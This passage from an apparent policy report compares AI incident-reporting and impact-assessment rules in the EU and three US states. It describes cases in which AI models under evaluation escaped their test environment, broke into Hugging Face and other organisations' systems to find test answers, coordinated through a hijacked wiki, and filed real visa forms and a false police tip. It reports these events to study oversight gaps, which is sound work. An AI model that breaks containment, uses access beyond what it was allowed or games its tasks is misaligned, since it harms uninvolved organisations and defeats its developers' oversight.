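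The provider's monitoring under Article 72 should include near misses, since it covers general experience with the system. But the results stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them or another duty applies. The European Commission describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. Because Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses, authorities cannot count on a warning under it until the first serious harm occurs.

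### Where sector rules take over

Other EU laws already require incident reports in some sectors, and the Act tries to avoid duplicating them. If a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting rules, the Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights, as activeMind.legal's *Article 73* sets out. The same applies to AI in medical devices. The table combines these provisions with the draft guidance and the July amendment.

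| System | What the provider reports under Article 73 | Other rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University admissions software | All serious incidents | None specific to the sector |
| Medical devices | Rights infringements only | The EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests |
| Credit scoring by a financial firm that built its own system | Rights infringements only | The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for major computer incidents |
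| Critical infrastructure in Annex III | Rights infringements only, on one reading of the draft | The NIS2 and Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directives |
| Lifts and toys | All serious incidents | Product laws, so a provider may have to report twice |
| Machinery | Nothing directly | New rules under the machinery regulation, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Motor vehicles and aircraft | Nothing | Their own safety laws |

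The draft guidance still classifies machinery with lifts and toys because the Commission wrote it before the July amendment moved machinery to the group of products that have their own rules.

A fatal overdose at the hospital would therefore be reported to the medical-device authorities and not under the AI Act. This is reasonable, since those authorities have much more experience with injured patients. If the software gave women worse doses than men on a large scale, Article 73 would apply as well. But one fault could cause both the overdose and the unequal dosing. Two authorities might then each investigate half of it, and the hospital would have no FRIA to give either of them.

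The financial rules fit less well because DORA covers major computer failures and attacks, while a credit model can make bad decisions on computers that work perfectly. The exception also depends on who built the model. A bank that developed its own is both a provider and a financial firm. A software company that sells the same kind of model to banks may not be a financial firm, and would then have to report all serious incidents.

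### The gap in critical infrastructure

Deployers of AI in critical infrastructure are exempt from the FRIA, yet providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of that infrastructure within the Act's shortest time limit. This contrast is defensible if the main danger is physical. A water company, for example, needs engineers to study how the pumps could fail, and a questionnaire about rights would add little to their analysis.

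The draft guidance undermines this defence. NIS2 and CER already require operators in sectors such as water, gas and electricity to report disruptions. CER sets a 24-hour limit, while NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. The European Commission therefore concludes that the AI Act's reporting duty for critical infrastructure covers only violations of fundamental rights. On this reading, the two-day limit for disruptions would have almost no use in the sectors it seems designed for, and providers would have to report only violations of fundamental rights, which no deployer in these sectors had to assess.

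In one of the draft's examples, an AI system that decides which areas lose power during a shortage uses a stand-in for household income and systematically cuts off poorer districts. In another, a system for scheduling pipe repairs relies on a variable that correlates with ethnicity, which delays safe water for disadvantaged groups. If the electricity company had been required to carry out a FRIA, it would have had to identify who was likely to be affected and how, and would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem.

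The Commission's conclusion also looks doubtful. The exception in Article 73 is for providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules. NIS2 and CER mostly bind the companies that run the infrastructure, which are often only deployers of the AI. A firm that sells pump-control software to a water company may have no duty under either directive. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission assumes that such a firm does report, since it says that an irreversible disruption reported by an operator under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if the firm's system caused it. In the final guidance, the Commission will have to choose between the two passages, and the second is closer to the Act's text.

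The sector rules handle near misses better than the AI Act does. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, and CER covers those that could significantly disrupt an essential service. A water company may therefore have to report a near miss that the AI Act does not cover.

### The draft European standard on risk management

Even when no FRIA is required, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under Article 9. European standards bodies are writing a standard for this, prEN 18228. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before a public enquiry. A revised scope was still awaiting approval at that point.

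The draft standard prEN 18228 has requirements for identifying, addressing and reducing risks throughout a system's life. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people. General risk standards such as ISO 31000 focus instead on an organisation's own objectives. If the EU adopts prEN 18228 as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

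It could fix some of the mismatches between the two records. The maker of the power-cutting system would have to consider poorer districts even though the electricity company has no such duty. The maker of the admissions software could use its list of risks to rights when writing the instructions for universities, which would then have better information for their FRIAs. Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from their monitoring under Article 72, so incidents and near misses should lead a provider to change its list of risks. Deployers have no equally firm duty to revise a FRIA after an incident.

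A risk management standard cannot change who reports or what they report, and it does not entitle the university to see the provider's full risk assessment. Unless the two agree otherwise in their contract, the university will mostly have to rely on the instructions for use.

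## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its AI models could attack software. The models left their isolated test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in search of the answers to the test. The EU's rules for high-risk systems assume that a provider sells a system and a deployer uses it, which does not describe this incident.

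### What happened, and when

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model. OpenAI said in an update to its first disclosure that it had never meant to release this model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform.

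| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices a model communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4 to 8 July | The models' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the affected service and resumes its security evaluations |
| 10 to 13 July | The models compromise Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
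| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings |

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research also investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. This period includes the attack but not the warning signs in May or the discovery on 19 July, so those dates come from OpenAI's own account.

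Nobody has published the exact date OpenAI told the European AI Office. According to Foo (2026), an EU official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI must therefore have done so by 21 July, and probably no earlier than 20 July, when it made the connection to Hugging Face.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

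The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

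The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, turns this phrase into four deadlines for a first report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of them, five and fifteen days. The other two match deadlines in Article 73, which sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems.

| Harm | First report within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
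| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights as breaches, and says companies must send follow-up reports until they resolve the incident. If the five-day reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July, and it met that deadline if its message to the Commission counts as a report. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the official form to November 2025, but it is unclear whether OpenAI used it.

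The duty to assess risks is broader than the duty to report. It covers systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use, so a provider cannot limit its assessment to what customers might do.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. Since the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased, Küsters sees no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office.

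Küsters seems right about the internal research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. But Küsters does not discuss GPT-5.6 Sol, which was presumably already on the market, since OpenAI described only the research model as "pre-release". The exemption covers testing before release, so a company cannot easily rely on it when testing a model it already sells.

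This gives Bastians and Herbosch's first claim narrow support in the text. Sol's part in the attack was much smaller than the research model's, so the harm is harder to call serious if only Sol's actions count. If the whole attack counts because a released model took part, the duty to report depends on which models the company happened to test together. Their second claim is easier to defend, because an attack by the research model alone could have done almost the same damage without any clear duty to report it.

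A duty could arise in two other ways. First, the exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained environment. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. Second, a lawyer could argue that breaking into someone else's servers is not testing of any kind, so the exemption never covered it. Even then, Article 55 would apply only if the model was on the market.

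The other route is the Code, whose incident commitments apply across a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, the Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance and cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the research model, it might have broken a commitment without breaking the law.

A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident can report it anyway, as OpenAI did in a separate case. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the event did not obviously meet the Act's threshold, and that the Commission had not named the provision under which OpenAI filed. The Code makes such reports less risky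 by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The same event under different definitions

The legal question is both whether the model was covered and whether the event was serious enough. The table applies the definitions from earlier sections and the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches to the Hugging Face breach.

| Definition | Likely classification | Main reason |
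| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | AI incident, and arguably also a serious hazard | It harmed a company, and could have done far more damage |
| Draft ISO/IEC 25870 | AI incident | It resulted in harm |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Probably not a serious incident | None of the four outcomes clearly occurred |
| Code of Practice | Probably a serious incident | It was a cyberattack on another company |

The OECD's definition applies even though the models were still being tested. Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion and repair its systems, and its losses count as harm to property. The OECD's incident monitor includes a similar case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), and its automated explanation attributes unauthorised access directly to a malfunction involving AI.

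Of the four outcomes in Article 3(49), serious harm to property is the closest match. But the test for property damage in the Commission's draft guidance suits physical damage, such as a crushed car, better than a compromised server that its owner has cleaned. The data theft might also have infringed someone's right to data protection, but OpenAI describes the amount taken as limited. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests that the disruption was irreversible.

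The Code gives a different result because it lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of harm. This makes sense for models that can attack computers, since a successful attack may be a serious warning even if the victim recovers within a week. But a company could then have to report an event under the Code even if it doesn't meet the Act's definition.

The draft ISO definition differs from the others mainly in placing the first incident earlier, in late May. A model's unauthorised access to the internet at that time could have led to harm, so the draft would count it as an AI incident. The OECD would classify it as a hazard, and Article 55 would not require a report. The broader definition could have been useful inside OpenAI, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the May observations meant and let the evaluations resume.

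### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. An error in the test setup had given the models internet access. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target, while another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. At least two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to a comparison published by WDEZ, a US radio station. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case and discussed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

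On 9 October it disclosed several more incidents, some involving government websites. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* covered the case in October 2026. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

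| Incident | When it happened | Public disclosure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 21 July | Compromised servers and copied data |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April to July | 30 July | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | 9 October | 20 applications, none processed |
| Anthropic: police tip | July | 9 October | One false tip, marked as spam |

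The incidents that did the least harm took the longest to become public. This is understandable, because a false tip in a spam folder attracts less attention than an intrusion. But the tip was harmless because the police's spam filter caught it. If a detective had followed it up, the tip could have wasted time or put an innocent person under suspicion. It was at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but would not have been a serious incident under the AI Act.

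A legal deadline would not necessarily have shortened the delay. The Code's reporting periods start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents cannot be late in reporting them. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, and for reporting the visa applications to the government itself. But some of those applications date from August, after the company had told the public that models it was testing were reaching real systems. The July findings concerned cybersecurity tests, and the company evidently had not applied the lesson to a test about filling in forms. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

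Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events. The US government has started to change this by demanding immediate disclosure. Hoefer describes the voluntary practices for handling incidents during training that NIST and two US security agencies published in October.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission can ask a company for information even when the company's duty to report is in doubt. In August 2026 it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests specifically about the incidents. It considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and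 Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In this case, an authority has asked two companies what they changed in their assessments after specific events. Most of the other frameworks lack this link between incidents and assessments, and the organisation usually decides whether an incident reopens its assessment.

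Under the Code's measures, as Hennis describes them, a company must also reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. It must consider such events when it identifies risks, and they can require it to update its report on a particular model. The Act never mentions near misses, but all three of these requirements cover them. A signatory that took these measures seriously in its research would have had good reason to revisit its assessment in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

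*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

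That argument has some basis in Article 55, which mentions risks from development. It may be easier to make than an argument about late reporting, since OpenAI informed the Commission quickly and the harm may not have met the Act's definition. But the assessment duty also applies only to models that the Act covers, so the Commission would still have to deal with the exemption for testing. Its case would be stronger if it could show that OpenAI had neglected a risk that its released models shared. Timing could be another obstacle, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the attack.

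### What an assessment for users leaves out

ISO/IEC 42005 is meant for developers too, but many of its headings make most sense for a system that people will use. The table shows how a developer might fill them in for a coding assistant, and what the developer would need to record for a test like OpenAI's.

| Heading | A released coding assistant | An internal test of attack skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
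| Intended use | Helping customers write software | Finding and exploiting flaws in software |
| Deployment environment | Customers' computers, with all safeguards on | An isolated environment, with fewer safeguards |
| Interested parties | Customers and the people who use their software | Any organisation whose systems the model could reach |
| Misuse or failure | A customer asks for help with an attack | The model continues outside the limits of its task |
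| Time of the assessment | Before release | Before the test, and after any near miss |

An assessor could easily overlook Hugging Face in the first version, because it did not use the models, was not the subject of their output, and had no part in the test. The same is true of the police in Philadelphia. An assessor who starts by listing users, and then the people those users affect, would miss both. It would work better to start with what the model could do if it left its environment and then ask who could be harmed.

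The risk belongs under system failure rather than foreseeable misuse, because misuse concerns what users do, and no person told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's findings show that a developer could describe this risk concretely. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI concluded that its models rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky approaches. An assessment could have listed impossible tasks as a hazard and required a safe way to stop.

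A more basic problem is that results for a released product may not apply to the same model in a test. OpenAI later found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and software setup could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. An accurate assessment of ChatGPT could therefore have greatly underestimated the danger of the test. OpenAI was also not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these evaluations. It believes the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

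Waiting until release to assess a model would be too late for this kind of harm, and the research model was never going to be released. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment has the same limitation because the deployer is responsible for it, and a model in a laboratory has no deployer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds a similar gap in US state laws and recommends that transparency rules focus less on deployment and more on non-public models. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

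A reasonable objection to assessing tests in the same way as products is that developers test models to discover dangers before release, and a long form before every test could mean fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports instead of one for each release, partly because this removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. They also warn that a company has a reason to assess less carefully if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment with no minimum content. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

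Most tests would probably need little assessment. ISO's draft allows a short assessment, which a developer could use to identify the tests that combine dangerous abilities, reduced safeguards and a possible route to the internet. It could then assess only those tests in full. The developer could also decide beforehand who may stop a test. OpenAI has since introduced a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts. The people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

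## Colorado, California and New York: assessment and reporting duties in state law

Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state. The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York has passed a similar law. Colorado has instead passed two laws on the use of AI in ordinary decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan.

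### The status of each law

| Law | Signed | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 | May 2024 | Never took effect |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, with amendments on 27 March 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

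Colorado postponed its 2024 act from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The 2026 act then replaced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending challenge by x.AI could still delay the new act.

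All three states also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order does not itself cancel any state law, and Congress does not seem to have passed a law that does.

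### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's repealed *Senate Bill 24-205* is still worth studying because it connected assessments, incident notices and international standards more closely than most laws do. It defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

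The act dealt with one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included limited proficiency in English, so the invented city's late payments to non-native speakers would have been a fairly clear example if the city were in Colorado and counted as "doing business" there.

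A deployer's impact assessment had to contain, as far as the deployer could reasonably know:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits;
2. any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
3. the categories of data that go into the system, and its outputs;
4. the categories of data the deployer used to customise it, if any;
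5. the metrics for evaluating its performance and known limitations;
6. transparency measures, such as telling people about the system;
7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment.

This is close to the content of ISO/IEC 42005, but it covers a much narrower range of harms. A lender could have left out of its assessment the risk that its system would approve loans borrowers could not repay, as long as the system did this equally to everyone.

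The deployer had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days after anyone made a substantial modification available. A deliberate change counted as substantial only if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, so someone would have had to consider that risk before knowing whether an update required a new assessment. The city would probably have missed this requirement because it treated its supplier's update as routine, but the yearly assessment would eventually have revealed the problem. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt under certain conditions.

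A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days at most. A near miss did not require notice. The attorney general could also demand the impact assessment and compare it with the notice, a comparison that the EU AI Act makes possible but does not require. Here too, an incident did not by itself require a new assessment.

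Developers also had a duty that would have fixed a weakness in the EU's rules. If a developer learned from its own testing, or from a deployer's credible report, that its system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer about the risk. A complaint from one city could therefore have led the developer to warn the ten others with the same software.

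### The legal benefit of following a standard

The 2024 act rewarded companies for following recognised frameworks in two ways. First, deployers needed a risk management programme, and the act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the yardsticks for whether a programme was reasonable. Second, a company that broke the law could raise an affirmative defence, meaning that it would escape liability if it proved certain facts. It had to show that:

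- it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review;
- it otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore not have been enough for the defence. If a certified lender first learned from a newspaper that its system discriminated, the defence would probably have failed, because none of the three routes had led to the discovery. The wording of the defence was also stricter than many summaries suggest. The act listed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" an equivalent for the programme, but joined the first two with "and" for the defence. A company with only the ISO certificate would have had to argue that ISO/IEC 42001 qualified on its own as another recognised framework, which had to be at least as strict as the act.

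The defence applied only against the attorney general, so a company could not use it against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary anti-discrimination law. Within these limits the design seems sensible, because it rewarded companies for finding and repairing harm, and was unavailable to a company that never looked for discrimination.

### What the 2026 act kept and removed

The replacement drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. The table compares the two acts, using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* for the replacement.

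| Duty or benefit | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial modifications | None |
| Notice of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Defence for following a framework | Yes | None |
| Warnings from developer to deployer | Risks of discrimination | Material updates, and changes to limitations or risk measures |
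| Notice to the person before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and complying with the 2026 act is no defence to a claim under other laws. The act provides no explicit benefit for following ISO/IEC 42001. A deployer may still want to write an impact assessment, because courts will divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases, and a careful assessment could help show who was responsible. It could also show that the deployer knew about the risk, so some lawyers might advise against writing one.

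Cost was a major reason for the change. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the new act followed several years of negotiation between supporters of stronger regulation and groups worried about costs, and many in the technology industry said the old act would drive companies away from Colorado. Ropes & Gray (2026) also points to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. The replacement passed with broad support, 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

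The new act improves the information individuals can get. After an unfavourable decision, a person can ask for the system's name, version number and developer, which would help in filling in the OECD's incident form. Developers must also tell deployers about updates likely to affect a system's performance, and keep version histories for three years.

No one has a duty to look for a pattern any longer. Each rejected applicant may get an accurate explanation without anyone noticing that the system rejects one group three times as often as another. The attorney general could investigate, but the legislature's budget for the new act assumed that his department would need only 0.4 of a full-time position.

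### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million.

A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

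- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

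A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that does not require harm to anyone. It is the closest to the Hugging Face case, but for it to apply, OpenAI would have had to find that its models had deceived the company itself and that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it was plainly too small to qualify under the other three.

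The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but in an emergency the developer must alert the appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the nature of the incident and its date among the required contents, whereas the date is optional on the OECD's form.

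Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the rule, which requires summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The duty covers models the public never sees, which is an advantage over rules that begin at release. A summary written in June 2026 would have been an obvious place for OpenAI to mention the unauthorised internet access of late May, but only if it had treated the event as relevant to catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's committee analysis explains that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about their assessments.

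Cal OES therefore receives forecasts and incident reports from the same companies, so it can check whether a company had foreseen what went wrong. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports needed for this check through records requests, and that even the copies shared with lawmakers may be redacted.

Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. In May 2026, its page on the law listed no published reports or summaries. If few companies have reported incidents, Cal OES may be able to disclose very little without revealing who they are.

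California may eventually receive fewer reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, even if they do not require reports to California. A developer could then satisfy SB 53 by reporting to the federal government. Companies would not have to file twice, but Cal OES would need an agreement with the federal government to keep comparing the two records.

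### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill initially differed from California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the version lawmakers passed in June 2025 imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the compromise replaced the bill's text with much of California's but kept several of the original provisions.

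New York's thresholds for models, revenue and catastrophic risk match California's, and its definition of a critical safety incident is nearly the same. The main difference is New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, December 2025) described this period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

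Under that wording, New York's deadline can fall after California's. If a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has escaped its control and injured someone, but takes until 14 March to determine that this meets the legal definition, its report is due in California by 16 March and in New York by 17 March. If it makes that determination on 1 March, its New York report is due by 4 March. New York's shorter period could therefore give a developer a reason to delay the determination.

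New York also has a dedicated office, DIGIT, within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, and the department can write more detailed rules. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its portal on 10 November and that incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

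### The laws side by side

| | Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | Colorado, 2026 act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses | Deployer | Nobody | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| What harm counts | Unlawful discrimination | An unfavourable decision about a person | Catastrophic harm, some deaths and injuries, dangerous deception | Nearly the same as in California |
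| What starts the clock | Discovering discrimination (90 days) | Making the decision (30 days) | Discovering the incident (15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency) | Determining that an incident occurred (72 hours) |
| Who receives the notice | Attorney general | The person affected | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| What becomes public | A summary on the deployer's website | A notice that the system is in use | Safety frameworks and model transparency reports | Safety frameworks and model transparency reports |

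The long deadline in Colorado's first act suited discrimination, because a deployer needs time to compare groups and rule out other explanations before it can conclude that a pattern is discriminatory. By contrast, a disaster that injures more than 50 people is visible at once, and the state may need to act before anyone understands the cause.

The assessor differs between Colorado and the other two states because a bank knows which applicants it refuses, while only a developer can test whether its model would help someone make a weapon. A bank can also compare last year's assessment with thousands of real decisions. A frontier developer has few or no catastrophes to compare with its assessment, so it must rely on tests and near misses. Compared with Colorado, near misses are therefore more valuable in California and New York, but those two states' laws leave most of them out.

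### Harms that fall between the laws

Many serious events are too large or unusual to fall under a law on individual decisions, but not large enough to fall under a law on catastrophes. The table applies the current acts to five cases, assuming each happens in the relevant state after 1 January 2027.

| Event | Colorado's 2026 act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A city's fraud software delays benefits for non-native speakers | Probably excluded as fraud prevention | Not covered |
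| A hospital's dosing software kills a patient | Excluded if it is a federally regulated medical device | Not covered, unless it involves loss of control of a frontier model |
| A lender's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race | An explanation to each applicant, but no report to the state | Not covered |
| A frontier model helps a poisoner injure 40 people | Not covered | Probably below the threshold |
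| A model in testing breaks into another company | Not covered | No report without injury, catastrophic damage or dangerous deception |

The first case is the most troubling because each of the two approaches independently excludes it. CalMatters notes that SB 53 does not apply to government systems that score people in ways that can lead to fraud accusations. Colorado's 2024 act also excluded some anti-fraud technology, but not when it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 act's exclusion has no such exception, though its wording is loose enough that a claimant's lawyer could argue it covers only fraud controls that the law requires. The claimant would still have to show that a late payment counts as an "adverse outcome", a term that mainly covers denials and reductions.

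Other laws cover some of these cases. Federal regulators receive reports about medical devices, and the rejected applicants can sue for discrimination if they discover it. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to certain businesses, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). They would therefore not cover a city's benefits office.

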